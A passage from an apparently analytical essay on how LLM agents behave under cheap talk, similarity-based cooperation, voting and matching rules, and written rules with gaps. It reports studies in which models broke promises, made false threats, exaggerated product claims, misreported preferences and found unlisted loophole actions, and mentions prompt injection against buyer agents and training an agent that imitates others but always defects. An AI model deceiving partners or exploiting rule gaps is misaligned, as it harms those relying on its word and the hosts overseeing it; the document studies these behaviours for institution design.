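People aren't fully strategic about messages either. *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (2026) summarizes earlier experiments in which human senders revealed more than theory predicts. Listeners often trusted too much even when they knew the sender's incentives, although in some experiments they were too cautious.

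### One-word promises in two games

In Madmoun and Lahlou's stag hunt, each player could broadcast one word before choosing. The players were Mixtral-8x22B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3, or two pairs of models from the same families. In the rounds where they cooperated, 73 per cent of the messages were "stag".

The other game was a ten-round public-goods game with punishment. As in Teo's tests, four players received 20 tokens a round. The experimenters multiplied the pot by 1.6 or 4 before dividing it equally, and players could then spend 1 token to take 3 away from another player.

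| Game | Cooperation without messages | Cooperation with messages | Should the gain survive strategic players? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt, four different models | 0% | 96.7% | yes |
| Stag hunt, two pairs of related models | 52.2% | 100% | yes |
| Public goods, pot multiplied by 1.6 | 48% | 71% | no |
| Public goods, pot multiplied by 4 | 55% | 100% | possibly, because giving is free |

The gain from promises in the stag hunt should survive among stronger strategists, because each player wants to keep its promise if it expects the others to keep theirs. In the public goods game, however, the multiplier of 1.6 returns only 0.4 tokens to a player for each token it contributes. A strategic player has no reason to punish in the last round, so by backward induction it would neither punish nor contribute in any round, whatever the players have promised.

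With a multiplier of 4 and four players, each token contributed returns exactly one token to its giver. A self-interested player is therefore indifferent between keeping and breaking its promise, and messages may determine which it does. Madmoun and Lahlou repeated this version with GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and o1-preview, and contributions rose from 0 per cent without communication to 100 per cent with it. They take the result as a sign that social dilemmas remain hard for frontier models without communication, but this version is not a social dilemma, because a player gains nothing by holding tokens back.

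Madmoun and Lahlou also report that messages lowered the average payoff at the 1.6 multiplier from 184.4 to 127.5 tokens, and suggest that agents signalling cooperation became targets for exploitation and punishment. These totals may not be comparable, because the games with messages may have been shorter. With the multiplier of 4, full contribution pays each player 80 tokens a round, or 800 over ten rounds, but the reported average is 480, exactly six rounds' worth. The lower total at 1.6 could therefore reflect missing rounds.

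### Restraint before any message arrives

Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, tested messages in a game closer to the prisoner's dilemma. In each period, two agents each choose to attack or do nothing, and any attack ends the game. An agent does best when it attacks and its partner does nothing, and worst when the reverse happens. The agents ran on GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini, and didn't know how many periods there would be.

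| Outcome, out of 80 games | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| neither agent attacked | 28 | 46 |
| both attacked at once | 27 | 7 |
| one attacked a partner that held back | 25 | 27 |

Messages made war less common, but only by reducing mutual attacks. The number of agents that held back and suffered their worst outcome did not fall. Because more agents held back overall, an aggressive agent had more partners to exploit.

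False promises are unlikely to explain these losses, because 33 of the 34 wars with messages began in the first period, before agents could read their partners' messages. The fall in the number of wars also came from first-period choices, so merely knowing that a channel existed made the agents more restrained.

### Which promises models keep

In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, in six single-round games. On average, the models broke 56.6 per cent of their promises. Most models usually did so without acknowledging it in their written reasoning, according to GPT-5.1's grading. However, the experimenters had assigned the promises, so a model might have treated its supposed announcement as just another part of the prompt. The result shows that such announcements do little to bind models, but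 it doesn't measure how often models set out to deceive.

In a companion study, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, let the agents make their own promises. Groups of five played each game for ten rounds. In every round each agent wrote a private plan, announced an action and then chose one. The share of promises that a model broke depended heavily on the game:

| Model | A game with few broken promises | A game with many |
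|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0%, weakest link | 61.9%, volunteer's dilemma |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.3%, weakest link | 96.7%, diner's dilemma |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 10.2%, tragedy of the commons | 98.6%, El Farol bar |

Two of the three models were most honest in the weakest-link game, where everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort in the group. As in the stag hunt, a player that expects others to make an effort wants to match them, so a promise of effort is largely self-enforcing. In the diner's dilemma, where the group splits the bill equally, each diner gains by ordering the expensive dish and is better off still if the others order the cheap one, so in theory there is no reason to believe a promise to order the cheap dish.

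Agents can break promises often without exploiting each other. In the diner's dilemma, groups of Llama agents announced they would order the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one, earning 2.99 points each out of a possible 3. GPT-5.2 agents broke promises about as often but ordered the expensive dish and earned 2. They rated each other's trustworthiness barely above 1 on a scale from 1 to 5. By then their announcements influenced nobody, as the theory of cheap talk predicts.

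Where models broke the most promises in the ten-round games, their private plans had already described the deviation in over 90 per cent of cases. The ten-round protocol asked agents to plan their announcement and their action separately, which may have suggested that the two could differ. This could explain the apparent conflict with the single-round games, where such acknowledgement was lacking.

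Misplaced trust reduced some agents' payoffs when Shi and colleagues mixed models in one group. Some models treated announcements as commitments and others treated them as cheap talk, which led to gaps in payoffs. These gaps lasted from the first round to the tenth, even though after each round every agent saw all the promises, actions and payoffs and wrote down how much it trusted each of the others.

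### False threats but few false promises of peace

Agents can also mislead each other without breaking a promise to cooperate. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026) had 20 GPT-5-mini agents play a game in which they build industry and military forces, attack neighbours and draw on a shared natural resource. If the resource runs out, everybody loses. In some versions, each agent declared whom, if anybody, it would attack next.

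When the prompt gave agents no permission to lie, 44 per cent of their declarations turned out false, compared with 65 per cent when it allowed lying. In most of these cases, the agent didn't carry out a threat or attacked a different target from the one it had named. Agents promised peace and then attacked in only about 0.4 to 2 per cent of declarations.

The study counts any mismatch between a declaration and the next move as a lie, but an agent might honestly have changed its mind after seeing its neighbours' new forces. The low betrayal figure is also a share of all declarations, including threats, so it doesn't measure what share of peace promises agents broke.

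Declarations reduced the share of games in which the resource ran out from 40 to 7 per cent. But attacks rose from 303 to 334 per game, and the share of agents that survived fell from 65 to 35 per cent. A host that measured only whether the resource lasted would consider the channel a success and miss both changes.

These agents rarely used the most obvious form of deception, promising peace and then attacking. An attack succeeds only if the attacker has more military units than its target, so a false promise would help the attacker if it persuaded the target to build fewer. Bhandary and colleagues suggest fear of retaliation as one possible reason the agents held back. If so, it might also deter stronger agents, which would see the same danger. But if GPT-5-mini didn't think of the tactic, or is disposed against it, neighbours that learned to trust declarations of peace would be vulnerable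 to an agent that did use it. Giving agents a record of their neighbours' past honesty made betrayal even rarer but left the overall rate of false declarations about the same.

### Buyers that rely on sellers' descriptions

A seller usually wants to exaggerate, however good or bad its product is. *Toolflation (2026)* examines a market in which seller agents rewrite the descriptions of software tools and buyer agents choose from the descriptions alone. It then compares each choice with recorded outputs of the chosen tool. The sellers received a neutral instruction that did not tell them to mislead anyone, but competition led them to make increasingly strong claims.

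This inflation stayed mild with four of the five seller models. The sellers mostly added features that their tools' records supported, although none removed claims that the records contradicted. But the gap between claims and evidence differed about tenfold between seller models, even though they all had the same rules, instruction, information and incentive. The limits on exaggeration therefore came from the sellers' dispositions or abilities. The market could get worse if one seller changed its model, even if the buyers and the rules stayed the same.

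*Verification Required* (2026) reports that models which persuade well as senders tend to resist persuasion badly as receivers, and vice versa. One of the Kimi K2 models succeeded as a sender in a small environment by inventing and exaggerating, but did less well in a larger one, where receivers detected more of its fabrications. Receivers also became more suspicious as the information they got became less credible. When the rules required disclosure, senders largely stopped fabricating and instead left out unfavourable facts, so receivers under such rules still need to check for omissions.

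Researchers can deliberately test such weaknesses in simulated markets. In Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), agents for restaurants deal with agents for customers, and the experimenters compare psychological persuasion, fake credentials and prompt injection, which hides instructions to the buyer's model inside ordinary text. Fake credentials test credulity in the sense used here. Prompt injection differs because the buyer may follow the hidden instruction without forming any view of the seller's honesty. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) adds ratings and warrants that buyers can challenge, and regularly asks sellers to choose between exploiting a weakness in the reputation system and complying with the system.

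### Why similarity can justify cooperation

A host may also pass on information about an agent's partner. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, gave agents a percentage that supposedly showed how similar their partner's decision-making was to theirs. The agents then played the prisoner's dilemma once, with the payoffs used above. Each agent was instructed to maximise its own points and told that its partner could see the percentage too.

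Suppose both agents plan to cooperate, and one considers defecting. The usual analysis holds the partner's choice fixed, so defecting gains 1 point. But if both agents run on similar models, the reasoning that leads one to defect may lead the other to defect as well. Let b be the probability that the partner makes the same switch. An agent that defects then expects

b × 1 + (1 − b) × 3 = 3 − 2b points.

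Cooperating earns 2 points, so switching doesn't pay when 3 − 2b ≤ 2, that is, when b ≥ 1/2.

The same reasoning applies if both agents plan to defect. An agent that switches to cooperation expects 2b points instead of 1, so it should switch when b is above 1/2. Above that value, mutual cooperation is the only stable outcome in which both agents follow the same plan. When b is 0, the agents' decisions are independent and both defect, as in the ordinary analysis.

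Philosophers disagree about this argument because an agent's choice doesn't cause its partner's choice. Under causal decision theory, an agent should consider only what its choice causes, so it should defect even against an exact copy of itself. Evidential decision theory can favor cooperating, because the agent also considers what its choice reveals about the partner. Kundu and colleagues offer their model to describe how language models decide and don't claim to settle which theory is right.

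They tested nine models at scores from 0 to 100 per cent:

| Model | Response as the reported similarity rises |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | always defect at 0%; reach full cooperation at a score between 60% and 80% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | cooperates most at a score of 80%, in 70% of its choices; never at 100% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | defects at every score |
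| GPT-4o | mixes both actions at every score |

Much of this cooperation seems to come from calculation. The reasons the models write down mostly concern their own payoff and rarely the joint total. When Kundu and colleagues made the partner's cooperation more valuable, which lowers the theoretical threshold to 20 or 10 per cent, Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma almost always cooperated once scores reached 10 to 30 per cent. At its highest reasoning setting, Gemini switched sharply from defection to cooperation around 50 per cent, in line with the theory.

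More reasoning therefore doesn't necessarily undermine the institution. Kundu and colleagues also cite Anthropic's evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7, which found that more capable models tend to view evidential decision theory more favourably. GPT-5.4 mini, by contrast, treats its partner's decision as independent and defects even when told that the two are 100 per cent similar.

### Scores that measure nothing

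The argument depends on b, the chance that the partner would switch if the agent did. The agents see a score that somebody else has calculated, never b itself, and they have to judge whether the score is evidence about b.

To test that judgement, Kundu and colleagues told five of the models where the score came from. The supposed sources included moral dilemmas, a personality test, a difficult academic exam, and two random controls, die rolls and coin tosses. Matching coin tosses would not make two agents alike in any way that matters to the game. Yet Gemini and Claude responded to random scores much as they did to the others, even though the prompt encouraged them to consider the source's relevance. Only DeepSeek and Gemma recognised the random scores as noise, but when such a score reached 100 per cent, DeepSeek still cooperated about 25 per cent of the time and Gemma about 67 per cent.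 No score made GPT-5.4 mini cooperate.

In the earlier test, Gemini, Grok and Qwen cooperated even when the prompt said the similarity score was unavailable. When the prompt gave the same information as a percentage of difference, Gemma cooperated only at 0 per cent difference and Claude always defected. In a three-player public-goods game, the theoretical threshold is still 1/2, but only Gemini cooperated at high rates when similarity was 60 per cent or more. A model can therefore do the right calculation in one version of the problem but not in another.

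Kundu and colleagues then replaced the invented similarity scores with measured ones. One method compared two models' answers to the same questions. In the other, a model estimated the similarity after reading its partner's answers and reasoning, without seeing its own answers. These estimates were high for every pair of models on every test, and depended more on the model judging than on the model being judged. On the academic exam, they were far higher than the similarity between the models' answers. The estimates fell when the models saw only their partners' answers, without the reasoning.

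Overrating similarity made the models cooperate more. When similarity was measured by agreement on the academic exam, the models earned an average of 1.02 points, barely more than if they had all defected. When they estimated it themselves from the same exam, they earned 1.62. Their own estimates earned them the most when based on explanations of answers to the personality test. That average was 1.80, about as much as with the contracts that Tewolde and colleagues tested. A host comparing only the payoffs would choose the less accurate method.

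Agreement between answers doesn't measure b either. Two models might reason alike about a prisoner's dilemma but answer hard exam questions differently, or agree about morality but choose differently in the game. GPT-5.4 mini is an example of the second problem. Except on the academic exam, its agreement scores with the other models were all at least 62 per cent, high enough to persuade some of them to cooperate. If it defects at every score, as it did in the first test, its real b is 0, and a partner that trusts the score and cooperates gets 0 points while GPT-5.4 mini gets 3.

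The theory of similarity-based cooperation can therefore be sound even if agents trust the scores too readily. A developer could exploit such agents by training one that imitates common answers and explanations but always defects. More careful agents would ignore scores that carry no information about b, so cooperation based on those scores should disappear as agents improve. Cooperation based on a good measure of b could last, at least among agents that accept the evidential argument. A host could give some agents random scores in a trial to help tell which kind of cooperation it has.

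## Votes and matchings that are safe only while manipulation is hard

A promise affects the outcome only if somebody acts on it, but a voting rule counts a ballot whether or not anybody trusts the voter. Matching rules, which assign people to schools or jobs, likewise use the ranked lists people submit whether or not anybody believes them. An agent can sometimes gain by manipulating such a rule, which means reporting preferences it doesn't have. For decades, economists and computer scientists have asked whether a rule can be safe because its users can't work out which false report would help them. Their work is the oldest developed theory of institutions that depend on limited ability.

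### A small election in which a lie pays

Suppose three agents choose a supplier from four candidates by the Borda count, which gives a candidate 3 points for each first place, 2 for a second, 1 for a third and none for a last. Their true preferences are:

| | First | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | B | A | C | D |
| Agent 2 | B | A | D | C |
| Agent 3 | A | B | C | D |

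If everybody votes honestly, B beats A by 8 points to 7. Agent 3 prefers A, so it reports A, C, D, B, which lowers B to 6 points and lets A win with 7. The other two agents can respond by ranking A last and reporting B, C, D, A. If both do this while agent 3 keeps its false ballot, B and C tie on 6 points, although no agent truly ranks C higher than third.

Changing how votes are counted doesn't solve the problem. In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved a theorem about rules that pick one winner from the ballots when at least three candidates can win and voters may hold any ranking. Under every such rule, either a single voter dictates the result or there is some election in which a voter does better by misreporting their ranking. The theorem doesn't apply to majority voting between two candidates.

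The theorem shows only that in some elections a voter can gain by lying. An agent still has to notice that it is in such an election and work out which false ballot to cast.

### Computational hardness as protection

John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick (1989) proposed relying on that difficulty. They first showed that under several common rules, including the Borda count, a voter can find the lie simply by putting its favourite first and then filling each lower place with any candidate that would still finish behind the favourite. In the supplier vote, agent 3 can't put B second, because B would reach 8 points, but it can put C second, D third and B last.

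Bartholdi and colleagues also found a rule for which this method fails. The rule compares candidates in pairs, elects the one that wins the most comparisons, and breaks ties by how well each tied candidate's defeated opponents did. They proved that manipulating this rule is NP-hard. No known algorithm solves every case of an NP-hard problem in a reasonable time as the problem grows, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. A manipulator can try every possible ballot only when there are few candidates, because the number of possible rankings grows from 24 for 4 candidates to about 3.6 million for 10 and about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ for 20.

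Protection based on computational hardness looks sturdier than the other kinds. An upgraded agent may start looking ahead to the last round or doubting promises, but NP-hardness limits every computer. In *Complexity of Manipulating Elections with Few Candidates*, Conitzer and Sandholm (2002) considered NP-hardness a reasonable measure of protection, especially when the voters are computational agents.

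Designers can make a familiar voting rule computationally harder to manipulate. In *Computational Aspects of Preference Aggregation*, Conitzer (2006) paired off the candidates before the count and dropped the one in each pair that most voters ranked lower. The usual rule was then applied to the rest. If the organisers publish the pairings before the vote, manipulation becomes NP-hard under the Borda count and under plurality voting, where the candidate with the most first places wins.

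Conitzer's proof constructs elections in which many of the pairs are exactly tied, so the manipulator's ballot decides each of them. With 30 tied pairs, there are more than a billion possible sets of survivors. He arranged the other votes so that the manipulator's favourite wins only against certain sets, and finding one of those sets is as hard as solving a logic puzzle known to be NP-hard. Few real elections have that many exact ties, so a single ballot usually decides few of the pairs or none.

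Drawing the pairings at random after the vote puts the manipulator's problem in a class thought to be harder still. In the elections that Conitzer constructed to prove this, calculating the exact chances of the manipulator's favourite is hard, but the manipulator's ballot doesn't affect those chances. An agent could estimate which of two ballots serves it better by simulating a few thousand random draws. The formal hardness of a problem can therefore be a poor guide to how well it protects an election.

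### Why hard cases protect few elections

A problem can be NP-hard even if most of its cases are easy. In *Nonexistence of Voting Rules That Are Usually Hard to Manipulate* (2006), Conitzer and Sandholm asked whether a voting rule could make manipulation hard in most elections where it is possible. They argued that in a large share of those elections, the manipulators can make either of exactly two candidates win. They also assumed that if every manipulator in these elections ranks one of the two first and the other last, the one ranked last doesn't win.

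When both conditions hold, a short search finds the manipulation. The manipulators work out who would win if they cast some arbitrary ballot. Then, for each other candidate, they work out who would win if they ranked that candidate first and the original winner last. With 20 candidates, this takes 20 trial counts. In the supplier vote, the search leads agent 3 to a ballot with A first and B last. A voting rule that meets both conditions in most of its manipulable elections is therefore usually easy to manipulate in those elections, and common voting rules clearly met the conditions in Conitzer and Sandholm's experiments.

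Other researchers assumed less about the rule and proved less about the search. Ehud Friedgut, Gil Kalai and Noam Nisan (2008) considered elections with three candidates in which every set of ballots is equally likely. They showed that if a rule treats the candidates alike and is far from a dictatorship, a voter who picks a false ballot at random has a non-negligible chance of gaining by it. Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel (2009), in *The Geometry of Manipulation*, extended the analysis to four or more candidates. With n voters and q candidates, the chance that a random election is open to manipulation is at least

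10⁻⁴ × ε² × n⁻³ × q⁻³⁰,

where ε measures how far the rule is from the nearest dictatorship. *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality* (2011) drops the requirement that the rule treat all candidates alike.

This bound shrinks only as fast as 1/n³ as the number of voters, n, grows, so manipulable elections can't become exponentially rare. Isaksson and colleagues conclude that hardness "cannot hide manipulations completely". But with 100 voters, 4 candidates and ε = 0.1, the guaranteed chance is only about one in 10³⁰. The true chance may be far higher, but the theorem doesn't show that any particular small election is at risk. Real ballots also aren't random, since voters tend to like and dislike the same candidates. The experiments with common rules are more useful to a host choosing a rule, and they suggest that a short search usually succeeds.

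Agents that can write and run programs could do such a search within seconds. Their main obstacle would be a lack of information, because the hardness proofs and the short search both assume the other voters' ballots are known. An agent that has to guess those ballots may choose a lie that backfires. Keeping ballots secret may therefore protect an election better than complicating the count, at least until agents learn to predict how others will vote.

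### A rule that gains from failed lies

Economists usually see no reason to adopt a manipulable rule, because whatever it achieves, some truthful rule achieves too. This is known as the revelation principle. To turn a manipulable rule into a truthful one, a designer can place a program between each agent and the rule. *Complexity of Mechanism Design* calls this program an "interface layer". The agent tells the program its true preferences, and the program submits whatever report serves the agent best. The agent then has no reason to lie to the program, and the outcome is the same as under the original rule.

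The argument assumes that agents would have found their best lies without help. In *Computational criticisms of the revelation principle*, Conitzer and Sandholm (2004) described a case in which the manipulable rule does better without that assumption. Othman and Sandholm restate it with simple payoffs in *The Cost and Windfall of Manipulability*. An organisation must assemble a team of a given size. The manager gets 1 point if no two members are friends, plus 3 points if it prefers one kind of team and gets that kind. The HR director gets 2 points if the team includes friends. Only the manager reports a preference.

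| Manager's true preference | Total points, team without friends | Total points, team with friends |
|---|---|---|
| a team without friends | 4 | 2 |
| a team with friends | 1 | 5 |
| none | 1 | 2 |

When a manager has no preference, assigning it a team with friends gives the highest total. But the manager would get 0 points from that team and 1 from the team without friends, so it would claim to want the team without friends. No truthful rule that also satisfies the other managers can therefore assign it the team with friends. The best truthful rule assigns it the team without friends, for a total of 1.

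If a manager reports no preference, the manipulable rule instead gives it a team with friends. The manager can still gain by asking for a team without friends, but it has to name the members. A manager that already wants a particular team can name them at once, while one with no preference must search the organisation for enough people who aren't friends with each other, which is NP-hard. The total is 2 if the search fails and 1 if it succeeds, the same as under the best truthful rule.

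Conitzer and Sandholm's rule is not a weakness-dependent institution by the definition used here, because its result with perfect strategists is as good as any truthful rule could give. Stronger agents would remove only the extra benefit it gives when agents are weak strategists. The ten-week database arrangement, by contrast, lost its whole benefit once the agents worked out their best responses.

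Such guarantees are rare. Othman and Sandholm prove that none is possible if any agent has two or more preferences for which it would lie in different ways. Suppose an agent's best lie leads to outcome X if it has one preference and to outcome Y if it has another. Under the guarantee, every mistake must raise the total. If the agent should have brought about Y but brings about X by mistake, it doesn't benefit, so the rest of the total must be worth more under X than under Y. But the opposite mistake must raise the total too, so by the same reasoning the rest must be worth more under Y than under X, which is a contradiction.

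In the team example only the manager with no preference ever wants to lie, so the conflict doesn't arise. An agent that ranks four suppliers could have any of 24 preferences, and the best lie may differ among several of them. Othman and Sandholm also warn that an agent that misses its best lie may submit a poor guess instead of the truth, and the designer must accept the resulting outcome. They find the theorem less discouraging for voting, because the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem shows that no reasonable voting rule is truthful.

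### Designing for agents that lie badly

Designers can also use limits on which lies an agent can tell. Suppose a platform wants to admit agents that have at least two of three qualities, none of which it can check, and each applicant can convincingly fake one quality but not two. If the platform asks for two qualities, an applicant that has only one will fake another and get in. If it asks for all three, applicants with two will fake the third and get in, but those with one or none can't get in.

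The second rule correctly separates deserving from undeserving applicants because some of the deserving ones lie. No rule under which everybody reports honestly could do this, since an applicant with one quality could always pose as one with two. But the second rule fails once applicants learn to fake two qualities, because one real quality is then enough. Unlike Conitzer and Sandholm's rule, it gives no guarantee against stronger agents.

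Jacob Glazer and Ariel Rubinstein (2012) analysed a richer version, in which people are limited in how they come up with a lie. A listener publishes the conditions that a speaker's answers must meet. A speaker whose true answers fail starts from the truth and changes the answer that a violated condition points to, rather than searching through all possible answers. The listener can then word the conditions so that people who should be accepted reach acceptable answers and others get stuck. A speaker that searched all possible answers would always find an acceptable set if one existed, whatever the truth, so the listener could no longer distinguish those who should be accepted from those who shouldn't.

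*Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification* (2021) covers the general problem, in which some false reports are impossible. It proves that when the revelation principle fails, finding the best rule is NP-hard, even if there are only two outcomes and all agents want the same one, as in the admission example. A designer who wants to exploit the agents' limits may therefore face a harder calculation than the agents do.

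Designers gain much less from agents' shallow reasoning about other players. Geoffroy de Clippel, Rene Saran and Roberto Serrano (2019) studied design for level-k players, who reason only a few steps ahead. For a rule to achieve its goal with such players, whatever the level-0 players do, the goal must satisfy almost the same incentive conditions as it would with players in equilibrium.

### How honest students lose their places

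A manipulable rule can also benefit users who know how to lie at the expense of those who don't. In *Leveling the Playing Field*, Pathak and Sönmez (2008) show this with three students and three schools that have one place each. The names in the version below are invented.

| Student | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | Birch | Ash | Cedar |
| Jon | Birch | Cedar | Ash |
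| Kim | Ash | Birch | Cedar |

Ash gives priority to Jon, then Ines, then Kim. Birch gives priority to Kim, then Jon, then Ines. Cedar never has to choose between applicants.

Under immediate acceptance, also called the Boston mechanism, each school first considers the students who listed it first and admits them permanently. The remaining students then apply to their second choices. If all three students are honest, Kim gets Ash, Jon gets Birch, and Ines gets Cedar, her last choice. But Ines has priority over Kim at Ash, so she gets Ash if she lists it first. Kim then applies to Birch, which has already admitted Jon, and ends up at Cedar even though she had the highest priority at Birch.

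Deferred acceptance differs only in that schools hold applicants provisionally and can drop them when somebody with higher priority applies. If applicants rank schools honestly, Birch first holds Jon and rejects Ines, who applies to Ash and displaces Kim. Kim then applies to Birch and displaces Jon, who goes to Cedar.

| Rule and behaviour | Ines | Jon | Kim |
|---|---|---|---|
| immediate acceptance, everybody honest | third choice | first choice | first choice |
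| immediate acceptance, Ines lies | second choice | first choice | third choice |
| deferred acceptance, everybody honest | second choice | second choice | second choice |

Under deferred acceptance no student can gain by lying, so Kim loses nothing by being honest. Under immediate acceptance she would have to list Birch first to protect her priority there. If she did and Ines still lied, all three students would get the same schools as under deferred acceptance. Honest students are therefore harmed when only some students are strategic. Similarly, credulous agents are in most danger on a platform where only some users have upgraded.

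Jon gains from Kim's honesty in this example without lying himself. Pathak and Sönmez prove that sophisticated students as a group do at least as well under immediate acceptance as under deferred acceptance, provided they reach the equilibrium that is best for them. Sincere students in effect lose their priority to sophisticated ones at every school they don't rank first.

Boston assigned more than 75,000 students by immediate acceptance between 1999 and 2005. A group of about 180 well-informed parents met before each admissions season and advised its members to put a less popular school first, or to follow a popular first choice with a safe second one. Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues found that nearly 20 per cent of students ranked two oversubscribed schools first and second, and that the rule assigned no school to 27 per cent of them. Many unassigned students could have got a school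 on their list by ranking the schools differently. This argument was critical to Boston's decision to adopt deferred acceptance, a change that the leader of the parents' group spoke against.

But honest students don't always lose under immediate acceptance. In *Playing on a Level Field*, Babaioff, Gonczarowski and Romm (2020) studied large markets in which schools sort students only into broad priority groups. They found that among both sincere and sophisticated students, many prefer immediate acceptance and many prefer deferred acceptance. Some groups even benefit from being sincere if others know that they are, perhaps because rivals avoid a school they expect sincere students to list first. According to *Best Response Dynamics in the Boston Mechanism* (2024), Barcelona, Charlotte and Chinese college admissions have also used immediate acceptance or a variant of it.

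### How often language models misreport

*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on language-model agents. Five agents submitted ranked lists to be matched with five partners, such as job seekers with companies. Every agent knew the matching rule and everyone's preferences, which made it as easy as possible to find a profitable lie. The agents ran on GPT-5.2, with reasoning set to "none", and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The experimenters ran 100 trials for each combination of model, rule, set of preferences (five in total) and story about jobs or schools (three in total).

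They also tested three rules besides immediate and deferred acceptance. In random serial dictatorship, a lottery decides the order in which agents receive their best remaining option. Top trading cycles lets agents exchange their priorities. Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance cancels claims that block other agents without helping the agent that holds them, which improves the matches but can let agents gain by lying.

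| Rule | Can a lie pay? | Honest reports by language models | Honest reports by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random serial dictatorship | no | 99–100% | 40–60% |
| Deferred acceptance | no | 95% | about 55% |
| Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance | yes | 87% | about 70% |
| Top trading cycles | no | mostly 70–90% for Gemini | 56–96% |
| Immediate acceptance | yes | by far the lowest of the five | many people misreport |

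The figures for the two kinds of deferred acceptance allow the closest comparison between models and people, because both got the same instructions and faced the same two sets of preferences. People were more honest under the efficiency-adjusted rule, where lying can get someone a better match, than under ordinary deferred acceptance, where it can't. The models were more honest under ordinary deferred acceptance, as theory predicts.

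The rules mostly produced the outcomes they were designed for. A matching is stable if no two participants would both rather have each other than the partners they got. Deferred acceptance gave a stable matching in at least 86 per cent of trials in every condition. When agents negotiated freely in randomly assigned pairs, their matchings were stable in 60 per cent of trials in the best condition. A matching is efficient if no applicant could have done better without another doing worse. Random serial dictatorship gave an efficient matching in at least 99 per cent of trials, while negotiation in random pairs never did so in more than 46 per cent. Agents that could choose whom to approach did better than those paired at random, and in a few conditions their matchings were almost always stable.

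For two of the sets of preferences, deferred acceptance, its adjusted version and top trading cycles would all have been efficient if agents had reported honestly. Some agents misreported under the adjusted version and top trading cycles, which made those two rules less efficient than ordinary deferred acceptance.

Hoshino and colleagues then checked whether lying had helped the models. Under immediate acceptance, the liars often got the same partner that honest reports would have given them, or one they preferred. In an earlier experiment that the study cites, people also lied under this rule but rarely found the best lie. Under the efficiency-adjusted rule, the models' lies often left them worse off, even when a different lie would have helped. The study couldn't show whether these models misunderstood the rule or overthought it.

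Lying under top trading cycles never helps the liar, so it should become rarer as agents improve. But under the efficiency-adjusted rule, better strategists could find the profitable lies that these models missed, and the 87 per cent honesty rate may partly reflect the difficulty of cheating. A host that picked this rule for its better matches would be relying on that difficulty, much as Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick proposed for elections.

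It is less clear why the models were honest where honesty is the best strategy. Some named the rule and its best strategy in their reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither, so they may have recalled a textbook result instead of working it out. If so, they might do worse under an unfamiliar rule with the same property. GPT-5.2 also lied more when the story was about jobs than about schools, even though the preferences and rules were identical.

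There is less evidence on voting and auctions. Hoshino and colleagues mention only scattered studies in which language-model agents vote or bid, and their own experiment covers neither. It is therefore unknown how often a current model would find the false ballot in an election like the supplier vote, where checking at most 24 rankings is enough.

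## Gaps in written rules and agents that search for them

A voting rule accepts any ranking, and its designer can work out in advance what each false ballot would do. The agent that ran the maintenance script on an empty table, however, found an action the host hadn't thought of. Finding an action that the designer's model left out is a different skill from choosing well among the actions it includes. Game theory can prove that an institution still works when agents choose the best of its listed actions, but the proof does not cover actions nobody listed.

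### A fishing quota and a second name

Suppose four agents each run a boat that can catch up to 20 tonnes of fish a season, and a tonne sells for 1 point. Together they can take 40 tonnes without harming the stock. Every tonne beyond that lowers each agent's earnings from later catches by half a point. Without a rule, each agent always gains at least half a point by catching another tonne, so all four catch 20 tonnes and each earns 20 − 0.5 × 40 = 0 points. If they caught 10 tonnes each, they would each earn 10.

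The host sets a quota of 10 tonnes per registered agent and fines an agent 2 points for each tonne above it. The fine is larger than the gain from an extra tonne, so catching exactly 10 tonnes is the best response whatever the others do. However, the host counts catches by registration, so an agent can register twice and catch 20 tonnes without a fine.

| What the agents do | Payoff of agent A | Payoff of each other agent |
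|---|---|---|
| no quota, everybody catches 20 | 0 | 0 |
| quota, everybody catches 10 | 10 | 10 |
| quota, A catches 20 under one name | −5 | 5 |
| quota, A catches 10 under each of two names | 15 | 5 |
| quota, everybody uses two names | 0 | 0 |

With two names, A pays no fine and earns 5 points more than it would by complying. An agent gains those 5 points from a second name no matter how many others have one, so if all four agents play their best responses, each takes a second name and the result is the same as without a quota.

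To prove that a strategy s is a best response, one holds the other agents' behaviour fixed and shows that

u(s) ≥ u(a) for every action a in the set A,

where u is the agent's payoff. For the quota, A contains the catches from 0 to 20 tonnes under one name. Landing 10 tonnes under each of two names isn't in A, so the proof never compares it with anything. The theorem is still true, but it describes a different game from the one the agents are playing. A subgame perfect equilibrium has the same limit, because it requires more comparisons but draws them from the same list. So does exploitability: an agent can gain nothing by deviating from the quota under one name, and 5 points once the list includes a second.

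*Extensive Games with Possibly Unaware Players* (2007) notes that standard game theory implicitly assumes the players and the modeller all understand the game the same way. The paper extends the theory to players who don't know all the available moves, including players who realise that someone else may have a move they don't know about. A host is in much the same position when it suspects a gap in its quota but doesn't know where the gap is.

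### The auction that was truthful for one name

Auction theorists met this problem in the well-known Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) auction. The auctioneer accepts the combination of bids with the highest total value, and each winner pays the amount by which its presence reduces the value the other bidders receive. Bidding one's true value is then the best strategy, as long as each bidder submits only one bid.

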